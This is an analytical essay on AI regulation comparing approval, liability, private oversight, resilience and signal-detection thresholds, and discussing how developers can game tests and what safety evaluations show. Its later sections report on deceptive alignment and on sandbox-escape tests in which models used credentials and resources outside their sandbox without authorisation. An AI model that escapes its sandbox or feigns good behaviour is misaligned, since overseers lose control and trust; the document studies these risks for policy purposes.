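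Approval also costs large and small applicants roughly the same. If it costs €5 million and takes a year, a company with €10 billion in revenue can easily absorb that, but a start-up with €8 million in the bank may not survive. Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting market concentration is itself dangerous. When many products depend on one model, attackers can exploit a single flaw in all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

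Ball expects pressure from lawyers, doctors, media companies and others whose work AI threatens. With a single regulator to lobby, they could seek rules such as one requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their own work. He worries less about technology companies, which he concedes have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

Legislators can reduce the effect on start-ups by exempting them. Illinois, for example, requires annual audits only of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Ball answers that a fixed threshold soon covers smaller companies too, but that applies mainly to thresholds based on the model. A threshold based on revenue would largely avoid this problem.

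### How liability is meant to replace approval

If nobody approves the invoice agent in advance, its developer needs some other reason to be careful. The main one is supposed to work like this:

1. The company releases the agent, which pays a forged invoice.
2. The customer notices the loss, traces it to the agent and sues.
3. A court orders the company to pay. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it caused. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court's standard.
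4. Because the company expects such orders, it spends money on safety before release, up to the point where another euro of care would save less than a euro in damages.
5. Its insurer, which will have to pay the claims, charges a higher premium if the company's safety work is poor.

Developers also face pressure from customers, who avoid products with a bad reputation, and from agencies such as the US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Reputation protects only people who know about the risk and can refuse the product, so it does not protect a stranger defrauded by someone else's agent.

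Legislators can strengthen individual steps. For example, EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* explains that since January 2026, a company in California can't escape liability at step 3 by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

Step 5 is less certain. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that insurance preserves a company's incentive to take care if the insurer can observe that care. If it can't, full cover would leave the company little reason to take care, so insurers typically sell partial cover and the company takes somewhat too little care. An AI insurer therefore needs a reliable way to inspect a developer's safety work. It also needs fairly predictable courts. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left American vaccine makers, day-care providers and municipalities unable to afford insurance or, in some cases, to get it at all.

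Another weakness is that under negligence, the more common rule, a company that has met the court's standard doesn't pay for the harm its agent still causes. If a carefully built agent causes €2 of harm per customer each year, a million customers bear €2 million of harm. The company therefore has no reason to sell fewer copies, or to keep the agent out of uses where the benefit is tiny.

### What developers know and what they pay for

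A party's knowledge of a risk can be a reason to trust it, because the party that knows the most may be the best one to decide how much care the risk needs. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works out when this party is the best one to decide. Judge Weeramantry supported the opposite policy, in which the party with the information carries the burden of proof.

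In the model, a company spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Each company knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across companies, so it has to set one standard for all of them. A company pays for harm only if somebody sues, which happens with probability *q*, and it can't pay more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)·*q*·min(*h*, *y*), and takes too little care whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*.

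Take two developers whose accidents would cost €49 million and €289 million, and suppose the chance of an accident is 1/(1 + *x*), with *x* in millions of euros. The best level of care is then √*h* − 1, which is €6 million for the first developer and €16 million for the second. A regulator that knows only the average harm, €169 million, would require €12 million from both. That is twice what the safer company needs and too little for the other. If both companies can afford to pay for any harm they do, the total expected cost of care and accidents, in millions of euros, comes to:

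| Chance that a victim sues | Liability alone | One standard alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46.0 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| 64% | 47.2 | 50.0 | 46.9 |
| 25% | 58.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Liability works better than the standard as long as victims sue more than about 44% of the time. In the middle row, the best policy uses both, with a required minimum of €6 million instead of €12 million, because the threat of lawsuits already makes the more dangerous company spend more than the minimum. Shavell stresses that using both is generally better than using either alone. This is a reason to keep safety standards but relax them where liability works.

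Developers don't always know more than regulators about the danger. Shavell extends the model to a case where the regulator has information that companies lack. For example, a security agency may well understand biological weapons better than an AI company does. If the company underestimates the harm, it will take too little care even if it is sure to pay for all the damage it causes.

Better knowledge also helps only if the company acts on it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the leading AI companies with investing more in safety than any law required, but notes that their voluntary commitments rely on self-reporting without outside verification. The investment is encouraging evidence of the companies' intentions so far, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if safety became expensive.

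### Where liability deters badly

The first problem is that a company can't lose more than it has. In the example above, if the more dangerous developer had assets of only €49 million, it would spend €6 million on care instead of €16 million, even if every victim sued. It would still spend €6 million if an accident could do €289 billion of harm. Governments can require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, but no company has enough to pay for a pandemic.

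Harm can also be impossible to trace. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice on the phone may never find out whose model produced it. The standard remedy is to raise damages in proportion. If only one injurer in four has to pay, that one pays four times the harm. This makes the first problem worse, because four times €289 million is €1,156 million, which the company may not have.

Finally, victims may decide not to sue. If the agent overpays by €15 for each of a million customers, the total loss is €15 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over €15. Class actions, which Thierer lists among the existing remedies, can help by combining the claims, but they are still expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Ball gives a similar figure for the United States, where victims get about half of what courts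 award, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control on the risks behind typical lawsuits, while activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. Most of the invoice agent's mistakes belong in the first group, because bank records show where the money went, customers notice large losses, and the company can probably pay. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen belongs in the second, because the harm would exceed any company's assets and investigators might never trace it to the model.

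Like Thierer and Wilt's checklist, *Counterpoint* relies on the courts but would also expand immunity for misuse by third parties. Companies would then need some other reason to guard against misuse.

### Private governance

Ball proposes private overseers to do that job. He accepts that a developer should be liable if its own model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, but not if a customer uses the model to commit fraud. He argues that nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used the telephone, and that AI will be at least as basic a technology. In his view, almost any misuse of intelligence is foreseeable, so a court could hold the developer responsible for nearly anything. He expects that juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards, and that victims would sue the richest company involved even if someone else was more at fault.

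The telephone comparison is only partly convincing. Ball says AI developers should watch for illicit requests, a task that would make no sense for an electricity company. A developer that can recognise and refuse a request to plan a fraud has more control over misuse than the providers of older basic technologies did.

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of them, meet its standards and undergo an audit every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort (the law of wrongful injury) over other people's misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it broke the standards or was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could also revoke a private body's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer that body had certified.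 Ball includes this penalty to give companies a reason to avoid the most lenient body.

Under plain deference, a company sets its own standard and judges whether it has met it. Ball gives both tasks to someone else, although the company still chooses who. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly argues for outside auditors with deep access to non-public information, because companies "grading their own homework" have a mixed record in other industries.

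Critics have good reasons to doubt that the overseers would be independent. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies, and that developers largely control what evaluators may test and publish. Ball suggests making the overseers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them can come from the industry. Revoking a lax overseer's licence may also be too severe a penalty to use. If most leading developers chose the same overseer, revocation would expose almost the whole industry to lawsuits at once, so a commission might hesitate to do it. Ball admits that revocation is a blunt penalty and would keep it for serious misconduct.

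Victims of misuse would also lose the ability to sue the developer, and the fraudster who harmed them may have no money to compensate them. Ball's main answer is that audits would prevent more of the harm. He also offers weaker versions of the protection, such as ending it once damage passes $500 million, or letting victims sue if they can prove the developer was careless.

California considered a similar bargain but removed the legal protection at its centre. An early version of the bill, SB 813, gave certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury and property damage, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, and does not require developers to undergo one. The state will designate official verifiers, but developers have much less reason to hire them than Ball intended.

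### The resilience view

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to concentrate on resilience, which they define, quoting the scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A bank that holds unusual payments for a day protects its customers from the invoice agent, rival agents and human fraudsters. Laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA make a biological attack harder whether or not AI helped to plan it.

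They propose four groups of measures. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. The second builds knowledge and expertise, for example by requiring transparency from developers and hiring technical staff in government. The third includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They think these three would help whatever AI turns out to be like. The fourth promotes competition and open models, and they recommend it more cautiously because it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

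These defences differ from plain deference mainly because they don't require anyone to trust the developer. They are meant to work even if a company is dishonest or its model is dangerous. However, hospitals, schools and banks would have to pay for many of them, while the company that created the risk might pay nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restricting developers also burdens the wrong party, since the criminal does the harm.

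The journalist Derek Thompson objects that AI develops abilities that even its makers don't expect, so governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor answer him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They argue that models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions provide a delay of a few months at most, and society will need the defences anyway. They add that software far better than any human at finding certain security flaws has been freely available for years, and that defenders benefited greatly from it.

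That history is only partly reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that 15-year-olds could once bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. They also admit that resilience takes competent, coordinated government, which the United States has not been good at. By November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues could list a series of breaches by AI agents, including intrusions into government data. A few extra months to repair its systems could matter a lot to a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Resilience therefore seems more likely to complement modest restrictions than to replace them.

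### Trust in the system's record

A regulator might trust an AI system because of how it has behaved, whatever the regulator thinks of its developer. On this view, a system should earn its autonomy as an employee does. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that organisations naturally work this way, letting a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down long before they gave it more serious work.

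The argument is weaker for a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to do otherwise, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. One would expect such a system to have a perfect record, so the record can't distinguish it from a trustworthy one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers already test for it and can examine a model's internals, and better AI also makes it easier to detect. They may be right, but then much of the trust depends on these checks, and a good record without them justifies less autonomy.

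Records also have statistical limits. If the invoice agent has made 10,000 payments without a mistake, its owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million payments a day, that could still mean up to about 300 wrong payments a day. If every payment so far was under €100, the record is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle an invoice for €5 million. A record doesn't carry over to a new version or a new use either, and Kalkar and colleagues recommend the same limit for outside evaluators' findings.

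The other argument for autonomy is that constant human approval soon becomes a formality. If an agent makes 600 payments a day and a clerk spends 30 seconds approving each one, the job takes five hours a day. If one payment in 2,000 is wrong, a bad one comes up every three or four days, and by then the clerk has probably stopped reading closely. The approval step gives the company somebody to blame but does little to protect the customer. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the law can make this worse by treating every system without a person in each decision as wholly unsupervised, which gives companies less reason to adopt better kinds of supervision.

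But even a bored clerk catches some mistakes, and a company may call approval a formality mainly because it wants to save the clerk's wages. Defenders of autonomy can answer that the same five hours would allow 15 minutes on each of the 20 riskiest payments. That is a much better use of the time, provided that the agent doesn't pick the 20, since the clerk would then be relying on its judgement again. Payment size and whether the payee is new are safer criteria, because the bank can check both itself.

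## Setting the threshold between two kinds of error

A regulator that restricts only the riskiest AI systems needs a cutoff for what counts as risky. Unless its tests are perfect, a lower cutoff means that it permits fewer harmful systems (missed harms) but restricts more harmless ones (false alarms), and a higher one does the reverse. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) uses signal detection theory to find the best cutoff. Its formula can lead a regulator to restrict nearly every system or nearly none, depending on the inputs.

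### How to find the best cutoff

Suppose a regulator tests every system and gives it a risk score. Harmful systems usually score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. To set the cutoff, the regulator needs estimates of the following:

- *d*′ is the discriminability of the test: the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless systems, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which the model takes to be the same in both groups.
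- *p*₁ is the probability, before the test, that a system is harmful, and *p*₀ = 1 − *p*₁ is the probability that it is harmless.
- *F* is the cost of a false alarm: the cost of restricting a harmless system minus the cost of permitting it.
- *M* is the cost of a missed harm: the cost of permitting a harmful system minus the cost of restricting it.

Assume that the scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, on a scale where harmless systems average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful systems then average *d*′, and the best cutoff *c* is

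*c* = *d*′/2 + (1/*d*′) × ln(*p*₀*F* / *p*₁*M*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The regulator restricts every system that scores above *c*.

The formula comes from comparing the two possible mistakes at a given score *x*. A harmful system is e^(*d*′*x* − *d*′²/2) times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. Restriction does less expected harm when *p*₁*M* times that number is greater than *p*₀*F*, and *c* is the score at which they are equal. This means the regulator should restrict a system whenever its chance of being harmful, given its score, is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed harm is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, *F*/(*F* + *M*) is about 1 in 1,000.

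In the following cases, 10% of systems are harmful and the unit of cost is one false alarm, so *F* = 1.

| Cost of a missed harm | *d*′ | Cutoff | Harmless systems restricted | Harmful systems restricted | Cost of mistakes per 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 555 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 93% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 1 | −4.2 | almost all | almost all | 900 |
| 1,000 | 3 | −0.07 | 53% | 99.9% | 582 |

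When a missed harm costs 9, the logarithm is zero, because harmless systems are nine times as common but mistakes about them are a ninth as costly. The best cutoff is then halfway between the two averages. A test with *d*′ = 1 is fairly weak, because a random harmful system outscores a random harmless one only 76% of the time. It is still useful here, since either banning everything or permitting everything would cost 900.

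When a missed harm has a weight of 1,000, the weak test is practically worthless because the best policy permits only about 1 in 80,000 harmless systems, which is almost the same as banning everything without testing. With *d*′ = 3, where a harmful system outscores a harmless one 98% of the time, a regulator using the same weight can permit 47% of harmless systems and still stop all but about one in a thousand harmful ones.

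So better tests let a cautious regulator restrict less at the same level of concern, and a company that wants to release its agent sooner has a good reason to pay for them. A relaxed regulator restricts more when tests improve. If it considers a missed harm only 0.3 times as bad as a false alarm, it restricts about 0.2% of harmful systems with the weak test and 64% with the better one.

### Red, amber and green lights

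Sometimes the regulator can decide without waiting for the score. In Kaivanto's model, the regulator chooses ε, the largest chance it will accept that the score would have changed its decision. It gives a red light, and restricts the system at once, if the best cutoff is so low that at most a share ε of harmless systems would score below it. It gives a green light if the best cutoff is so high that at most a share ε of harmful systems would score above it. Any cutoff in between gives an amber light, which Kaivanto calls "wait-and-monitor".

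Red and green are regions at opposite corners of a graph that plots the share of harmful systems restricted against the share of harmless ones restricted. Red surrounds the corner where every system is restricted, green surrounds the corner where none is, and each region has a radius of √2 × ε. Kaivanto illustrates them with a radius of 0.004, which makes ε about 0.0028. With that tolerance, if 10% of systems are harmful and *d*′ = 1, the light is red when a missed harm is more than about 240 times as bad as a false alarm, and green when it is less than about a third as bad. If *d*′ = 3, the light is red only when a missed harm is more than 3 million times as bad as a false alarm.

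The red light corresponds to weak precaution and the green light to the weak innovation principle, so a regulator can apply both with one formula. The strong principles don't fit this formula, because under them one kind of mistake counts as infinitely bad. If *M* is infinite, the cutoff is minus infinity for any finite *d*′, so a developer gains nothing by improving its tests.

The formula also shows why a regulator can't dismiss a risk just because it is improbable. Suppose only 1 system in 10,000 is harmful, a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a needless restriction, and *d*′ = 1. The cutoff is then 2.8, and the regulator restricts about 0.25% of harmless systems and 4% of harmful ones. But if a missed harm is 10 million times as bad, the regulator should restrict practically every system.

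Actual AI thresholds are much cruder than this, and some developers lack them for important risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models released in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a hacking test in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as "High" under its cybersecurity threshold and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic had no threshold for cyber risks, so the result triggered no protocol, though Anthropic may still have taken precautions.

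### When people distrust the tests

If *d*′ = 0, harmful and harmless systems are equally likely to get any given score, so the score is useless. The regulator should then restrict everything if *p*₁*M* is greater than *p*₀*F*, and permit everything if it is smaller. With a 10% chance of harm, the two are equal when missing a harmful system is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one.

Suppose one group thinks a missed harm is as bad as 8 false alarms and another thinks it is as bad as 10. If both trust a test with *d*′ = 1, their cutoffs are 0.62 and 0.39, and they agree on roughly 92% of systems. If both stop trusting the test, the first group wants to permit everything and the second to ban everything, although neither has changed its mind about how bad a missed harm is.

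Kaivanto uses this result to explain how losing trust in science could polarise the debate over AI. Even if the test is good, people who think it is worthless will act as if *d*′ were zero and fall back on their own views about probabilities and how bad each error would be. They can end up at opposite extremes even if nobody treats any value as absolute.

Disagreement can also create the mistrust. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) describes simulated agents who fully trust evidence from anyone with identical beliefs, and trust it less the further apart their beliefs are. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) finds that some mistrust of this kind is enough to split a scientific community permanently, even if every researcher is equally competent and none has taken money from industry. The simulated agents are very simple, so these results show only that such a split is possible. *Scientific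 Polarization* also discusses a model in which everyone forms better beliefs by listening to sources that have been reliable before. If that applies to AI, testers could win back some trust by publishing predictions that both sides can check later.

Real mistrust is probably less complete than *d*′ = 0 implies. Someone who dismisses a developer's own tests may still believe a university's. Even a weak test that both groups trust would bring their decisions much closer together.

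### The costs depend on the restriction

Whether a regulator should restrict the invoice agent depends on the specific restriction, because *F* and *M* vary with it. Suppose a harmful version of the agent would do €100 million of damage, the chance that it is harmful is 10%, and *d*′ = 1. A ban would prevent all the damage but cost €20 million in lost benefits, whether or not the agent was harmful. Requiring a person to approve large payments would prevent 80% of the damage and cost €2 million.

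For the ban, *F* is 20 and *M* is 100 − 20 = 80. For the approval rule, *F* is 2. A harmful agent under that rule still costs €22 million (€20 million of damage and €2 million for the approvals), so *M* is 100 − 22 = 78. The table also includes a ban that costs another €30 million because it leaves open security holes the agent would have closed.

| Restriction | *F* (€ million) | *M* (€ million) | Cutoff | Harmless agents restricted | Harmful agents restricted |
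|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of large payments | 2 | 78 | −0.97 | 83% | 98% |
| Ban | 20 | 80 | 1.31 | 9% | 38% |
| Ban that leaves security holes open | 50 | 50 | 2.70 | 0.35% | 4% |

A test result of 0 would therefore justify the approval rule but not a ban. The regulator also has to count twice any risk that the restriction creates, because that risk makes false alarms more costly and missed harms less costly. If the ban's total cost reached €100 million, *M* would be zero and no test result could justify the ban. Counting these risks answers much of Sunstein's complaint that precaution leaves out the risks it creates. The value of keeping a decision open has the opposite effect because it adds to *M*.

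Kaivanto would calculate the light for every candidate restriction and every combination of them, since two measures may interfere with each other. The regulator would then choose among the red-light options by cost-benefit analysis. Kaivanto uses the phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, as an example of a restriction with side effects. Some of the replacements proved toxic to laboratory animals, and they could cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. They may also have added to global warming. The calculation should include these effects, though the phase-out could still have been right.

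*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that AI rules may push developers to countries with weaker rules, let established companies capture the regulator, and let the state abuse its power to demand reports. Such moves by developers mainly lower *M*, because a ban prevents little damage when somebody else releases the same system from abroad. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that strict, broad rules in the United Kingdom alone could deny people there the benefits of AI without greatly reducing global risk. It also argues that doing nothing would leave the country with few ways to protect its people, and favours tailored obligations for the leading developers.

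Regulators can easily miss the costs of restriction if they judge a rule by counting accidents. Suppose an agent gets 3 payments in 1,000 wrong, clerks get 1 in 1,000 wrong, and a wrong payment costs €500. Replacing the agent with clerks reduces losses from errors by an average of €1 per payment. If the clerks cost €2 more per payment than the agent, the company loses €1 per payment overall, even though its accident record improves. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) proves more generally that a measure that counts only failures favours withdrawing the system whenever the fallback fails less often, however expensive the fallback is.

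### Disputed costs and open-ended uses

People disagree widely about how to value a catastrophe or a delayed cure, and Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will fight over every number in the formula. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists two related questions as unsolved: how to define acceptable risk in terms of actual harms, and how to make trade-offs when many effects are hard to quantify.

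These disputes can greatly change the decision. If one analyst thinks a missed harm is 9 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 90 times as bad, then with a 10% chance of harm and *d*′ = 1, the first would restrict 31% of harmless systems and the second 96%. With a better test (*d*′ = 3), they would restrict 7% and 23%. Here, improving the test would probably narrow the disagreement more than a long argument about how bad each error is. A better test won't always help, because two people who would both restrict every system under a poor test may start to disagree when a good one can distinguish harmful systems from harmless ones.

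When people can't agree on the inputs, they can still use the formula in reverse to work out which inputs would justify a given policy. With the weak test and the tolerance above, anyone who wants an immediate ban on systems with a 10% chance of being harmful must think a missed harm is at least 240 times as bad as a false alarm. Others can then ask whether that ratio is plausible.

General-purpose models are a harder problem because they have no fixed list of uses. The harms an invoice agent could cause are fairly easy to list, but the model inside it could also write malware or tutor children. People will misuse it, whether through carelessness or with criminal intent. Kaivanto therefore thinks the signal-detection model can justify supervised trials (regulatory sandboxes) of particular applications, but not of the general-purpose models behind them.

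That may be too pessimistic. A regulator doesn't need a complete list to consider a narrow restriction, such as making a model refuse requests for help with dangerous pathogens, because the people affected and the main harms and benefits are mostly easy to identify. But Kaivanto's objection seems right for a ban on the whole model, which would also remove benefits nobody has thought of yet.

### Developers who can influence the score

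The formula treats the share of harmful systems, *p*₁, as fixed, but the cutoff affects which companies apply. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from medicine. A drug trial costs $10 million, and the regulator approves 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million by applying, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If companies then submitted 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

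To deter companies from submitting bad products, the chance that a bad product passes must be no higher than the cost of applying divided by the value of approval. That limit is 1% in the billion-dollar example. If a safety test for an AI agent costs €1 million and the market is worth €1 billion, the limit is 0.1%, so cheap tests for valuable products need to be very strict. This deters only companies that know their product is bad. A developer that doesn't know how its agent will behave may apply however strict the standard is.

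Strict standards also deter companies with good products. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model companies that choose how large a trial to run and a regulator that cares about both kinds of error. A company with an effective drug for a rare disease may not apply if the trial costs more than it expects to earn. By the same reasoning, a small developer with a safe agent might never apply, and the regulator would have no record of this false alarm. In data on three kinds of drug, Hossain and colleagues find that the usual 5% standard fits the median revenue fairly well. That is reassuring about medicine, but a sensible standard for AI would depend on the costs and revenues of AI products.

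Developers can also choose which scores to show. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the site, but they also ran experiments there to confirm that picking the best version raises the score.

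The leaderboard measures popularity, but the same selective reporting would undermine a safety test. With a cutoff of 0.5 and *d*′ = 1, a harmful system passes 31% of the time. If scores were independent, a developer that tested five equally harmful versions and submitted only the safest-looking score would pass 84% of the time, and with 27 versions almost certainly. Versions of one model tend to score alike, so the real advantage would be smaller. A regulator can remove much of this advantage by requiring developers to report every attempt.

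A subtler method is to misdescribe how customers will use the system. Suppose the invoice agent gets 1% of printed invoices wrong and 20% of handwritten ones, and a tenth of customers' invoices are handwritten. Its true error rate is 2.9%. If the company tells the auditor that only 2% are handwritten, the expected error rate in the audit falls to about 1.4%, and the agent may pass even if the limit is 2%.

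Fines for false descriptions help, but deVadoss shows that no finite fine of the kind he studies, based on the gap between declared and actual use, makes a company completely honest when distorting the description improves its chances. The fine for a small distortion is tiny, so the company still gains from it. Larger fines reduce how much a company can hide, and quadrupling the fine halves the maximum.

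He also proposes a secret audit. The auditor picks a random set of real tasks in advance, commits to the choice without revealing it, and judges the results afterwards. Neither the company nor the system can treat those tasks specially, as long as the judging is independent and nobody can detect it while the system is working. His evidence consists of proofs and simulated data, with no tests on a real AI system. The audit also needs real customers, so it can't supply evidence before the first release, which is the larger drawback for a precautionary regulator.

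### Evidence that arrives over time

Kaivanto's basic model has a single decision date, so "wait-and-monitor" is a slightly odd name for the amber region. If the regulator has a score and must decide today, the formula yields a decision to restrict or permit even in that region, so any argument for waiting has to be based on option value.

Repeated testing also gives a bad product many chances to pass if the developer can stop as soon as the results look good. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) design rules for this situation using an e-process, a running measure of evidence. For a bad product, this measure averages at most 1 no matter when the developer stops, so the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100.

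The regulator can attach rewards to these levels. Suppose entering the trial costs a developer €10 million. The regulator could grant access to a small market worth €40 million at level 10, and to a further market worth €600 million at level 100. A developer with a bad product can expect at most 40/10 + 600/100 = €10 million from the two markets, so it can't expect a profit however it times its exit.

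This solves the problem of well-timed stopping, but it protects the public only indirectly, because Chugg and colleagues limit what a bad product earns on average, not the damage it does if it gets through. If an unsafe agent has a 1-in-10 chance of reaching the small market and would do €1 billion of damage there, the expected damage could be as high as €100 million, ten times what the developer paid to enter. The regulator would still need Kaivanto's comparison of costs to decide how much evidence to require at each level.

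## What safety tests can tell a regulator

The threshold calculation starts from a risk score, which has to come from testing the system. Developers and outside testers test a model's capability (what it can do if it tries), its propensity (what it tends to do when it can choose) and its safeguards (whether the protections around it hold). Tests of the invoice agent would check whether it can get money out of an account without permission (capability), whether it does so when a deadline is close (propensity) and whether the spending cap stops it (safeguards).

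If capability tests show that a model can't do serious damage, its tendencies hardly matter and a regulator can stop there. This is true of fewer models every year. For the others, the regulator has to base its decision on the model's tendencies and safeguards, which are harder to measure than its capabilities.

### Tests of what a model can do

A capability test measures how often a model succeeds at a hard task. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to find 1,829 software flaws that other people have already published. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Near the top of the scale, the misses are more informative. Opus 5.5 missed about 342 flaws and Mythos 5.2 missed about 190. The score doesn't show whether the skill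 will do harm, because defenders want it too. An engineer at Mozilla told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had produced roughly twice the results of its predecessor when searching for flaws in the Firefox browser.

Someone has to say which score is too high before a test score can lead to a decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic puts its recent models between the two.

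For Mythos 5.2, part of the evidence came from research exercises with human participants, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but he complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have met it, so close calls are "a function of vibes".

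A precautionary regulator would set the threshold before the test, with the kind of margin for error that Raman and colleagues recommend, and would have an outsider run the test. A trust-based regulator would leave the judgement to Anthropic and ask it to publish the data. Publication helped here because a critic could check the conclusion and point out where the reasoning was weak.

The difference matters most when an estimate is close to a threshold. Anthropic also monitors whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research and development. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures showed no sustained doubling. Mowshowitz reports that in November METR, an outside evaluation group, put the acceleration inside the company at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed. A regulator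 who goes by the best estimate would side with Anthropic, but one who wants a safety margin would side with Mowshowitz, because the range extends well past 2.

### Tests of what a model tends to do

Agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Sandboxes sometimes have flaws that let agents get past these limits. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Anthropic's models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful placed outside, to see what the models would do when they encountered a flaw.

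The news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The researchers built 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. Each scenario gave the model an ordinary maintenance task. A file, a credential such as a password, or a simulated internet service outside the sandbox would help the model finish it. The instructions might stress urgency, but they never told the model to leave the sandbox or gave it permission to. A second, hardened sandbox surrounded the first, and the models ran without the safeguards that customers get.

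| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Used outside resources without reasonable authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The middle column comes from Pogorelec and the last from 杨. The middle column probably includes cases where the model's behavior was partly excusable, which would explain its higher rates. The newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they mostly left what they found alone.

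The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to distinguish from chance, which would produce differences of about 0.6 percentage points even with 1,700 independent scenarios for each model. The gap between either figure and 39% is far too large to be chance, so the newer models do behave better on these scenarios.

The rate of misuse in ordinary use also depends on how often an agent meets a hole with something tempting behind it. The test can't measure this because it supplies both every time. If this happened in one task in 10,000, Mythos 5.2 would misuse something in about 3 tasks per million and Mythos 5 in about 39. But O'Rahilly and Kaviani warn that more capable models get better at finding ways out. If Mythos 5.2 found holes ten times as often, its rate would rise to 31 per million, and most of the improvement would be gone. The test is therefore good evidence about which model handles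 temptation better but poor evidence about how many incidents to expect. Anthropic also cautions against reading the percentages as real-world rates.

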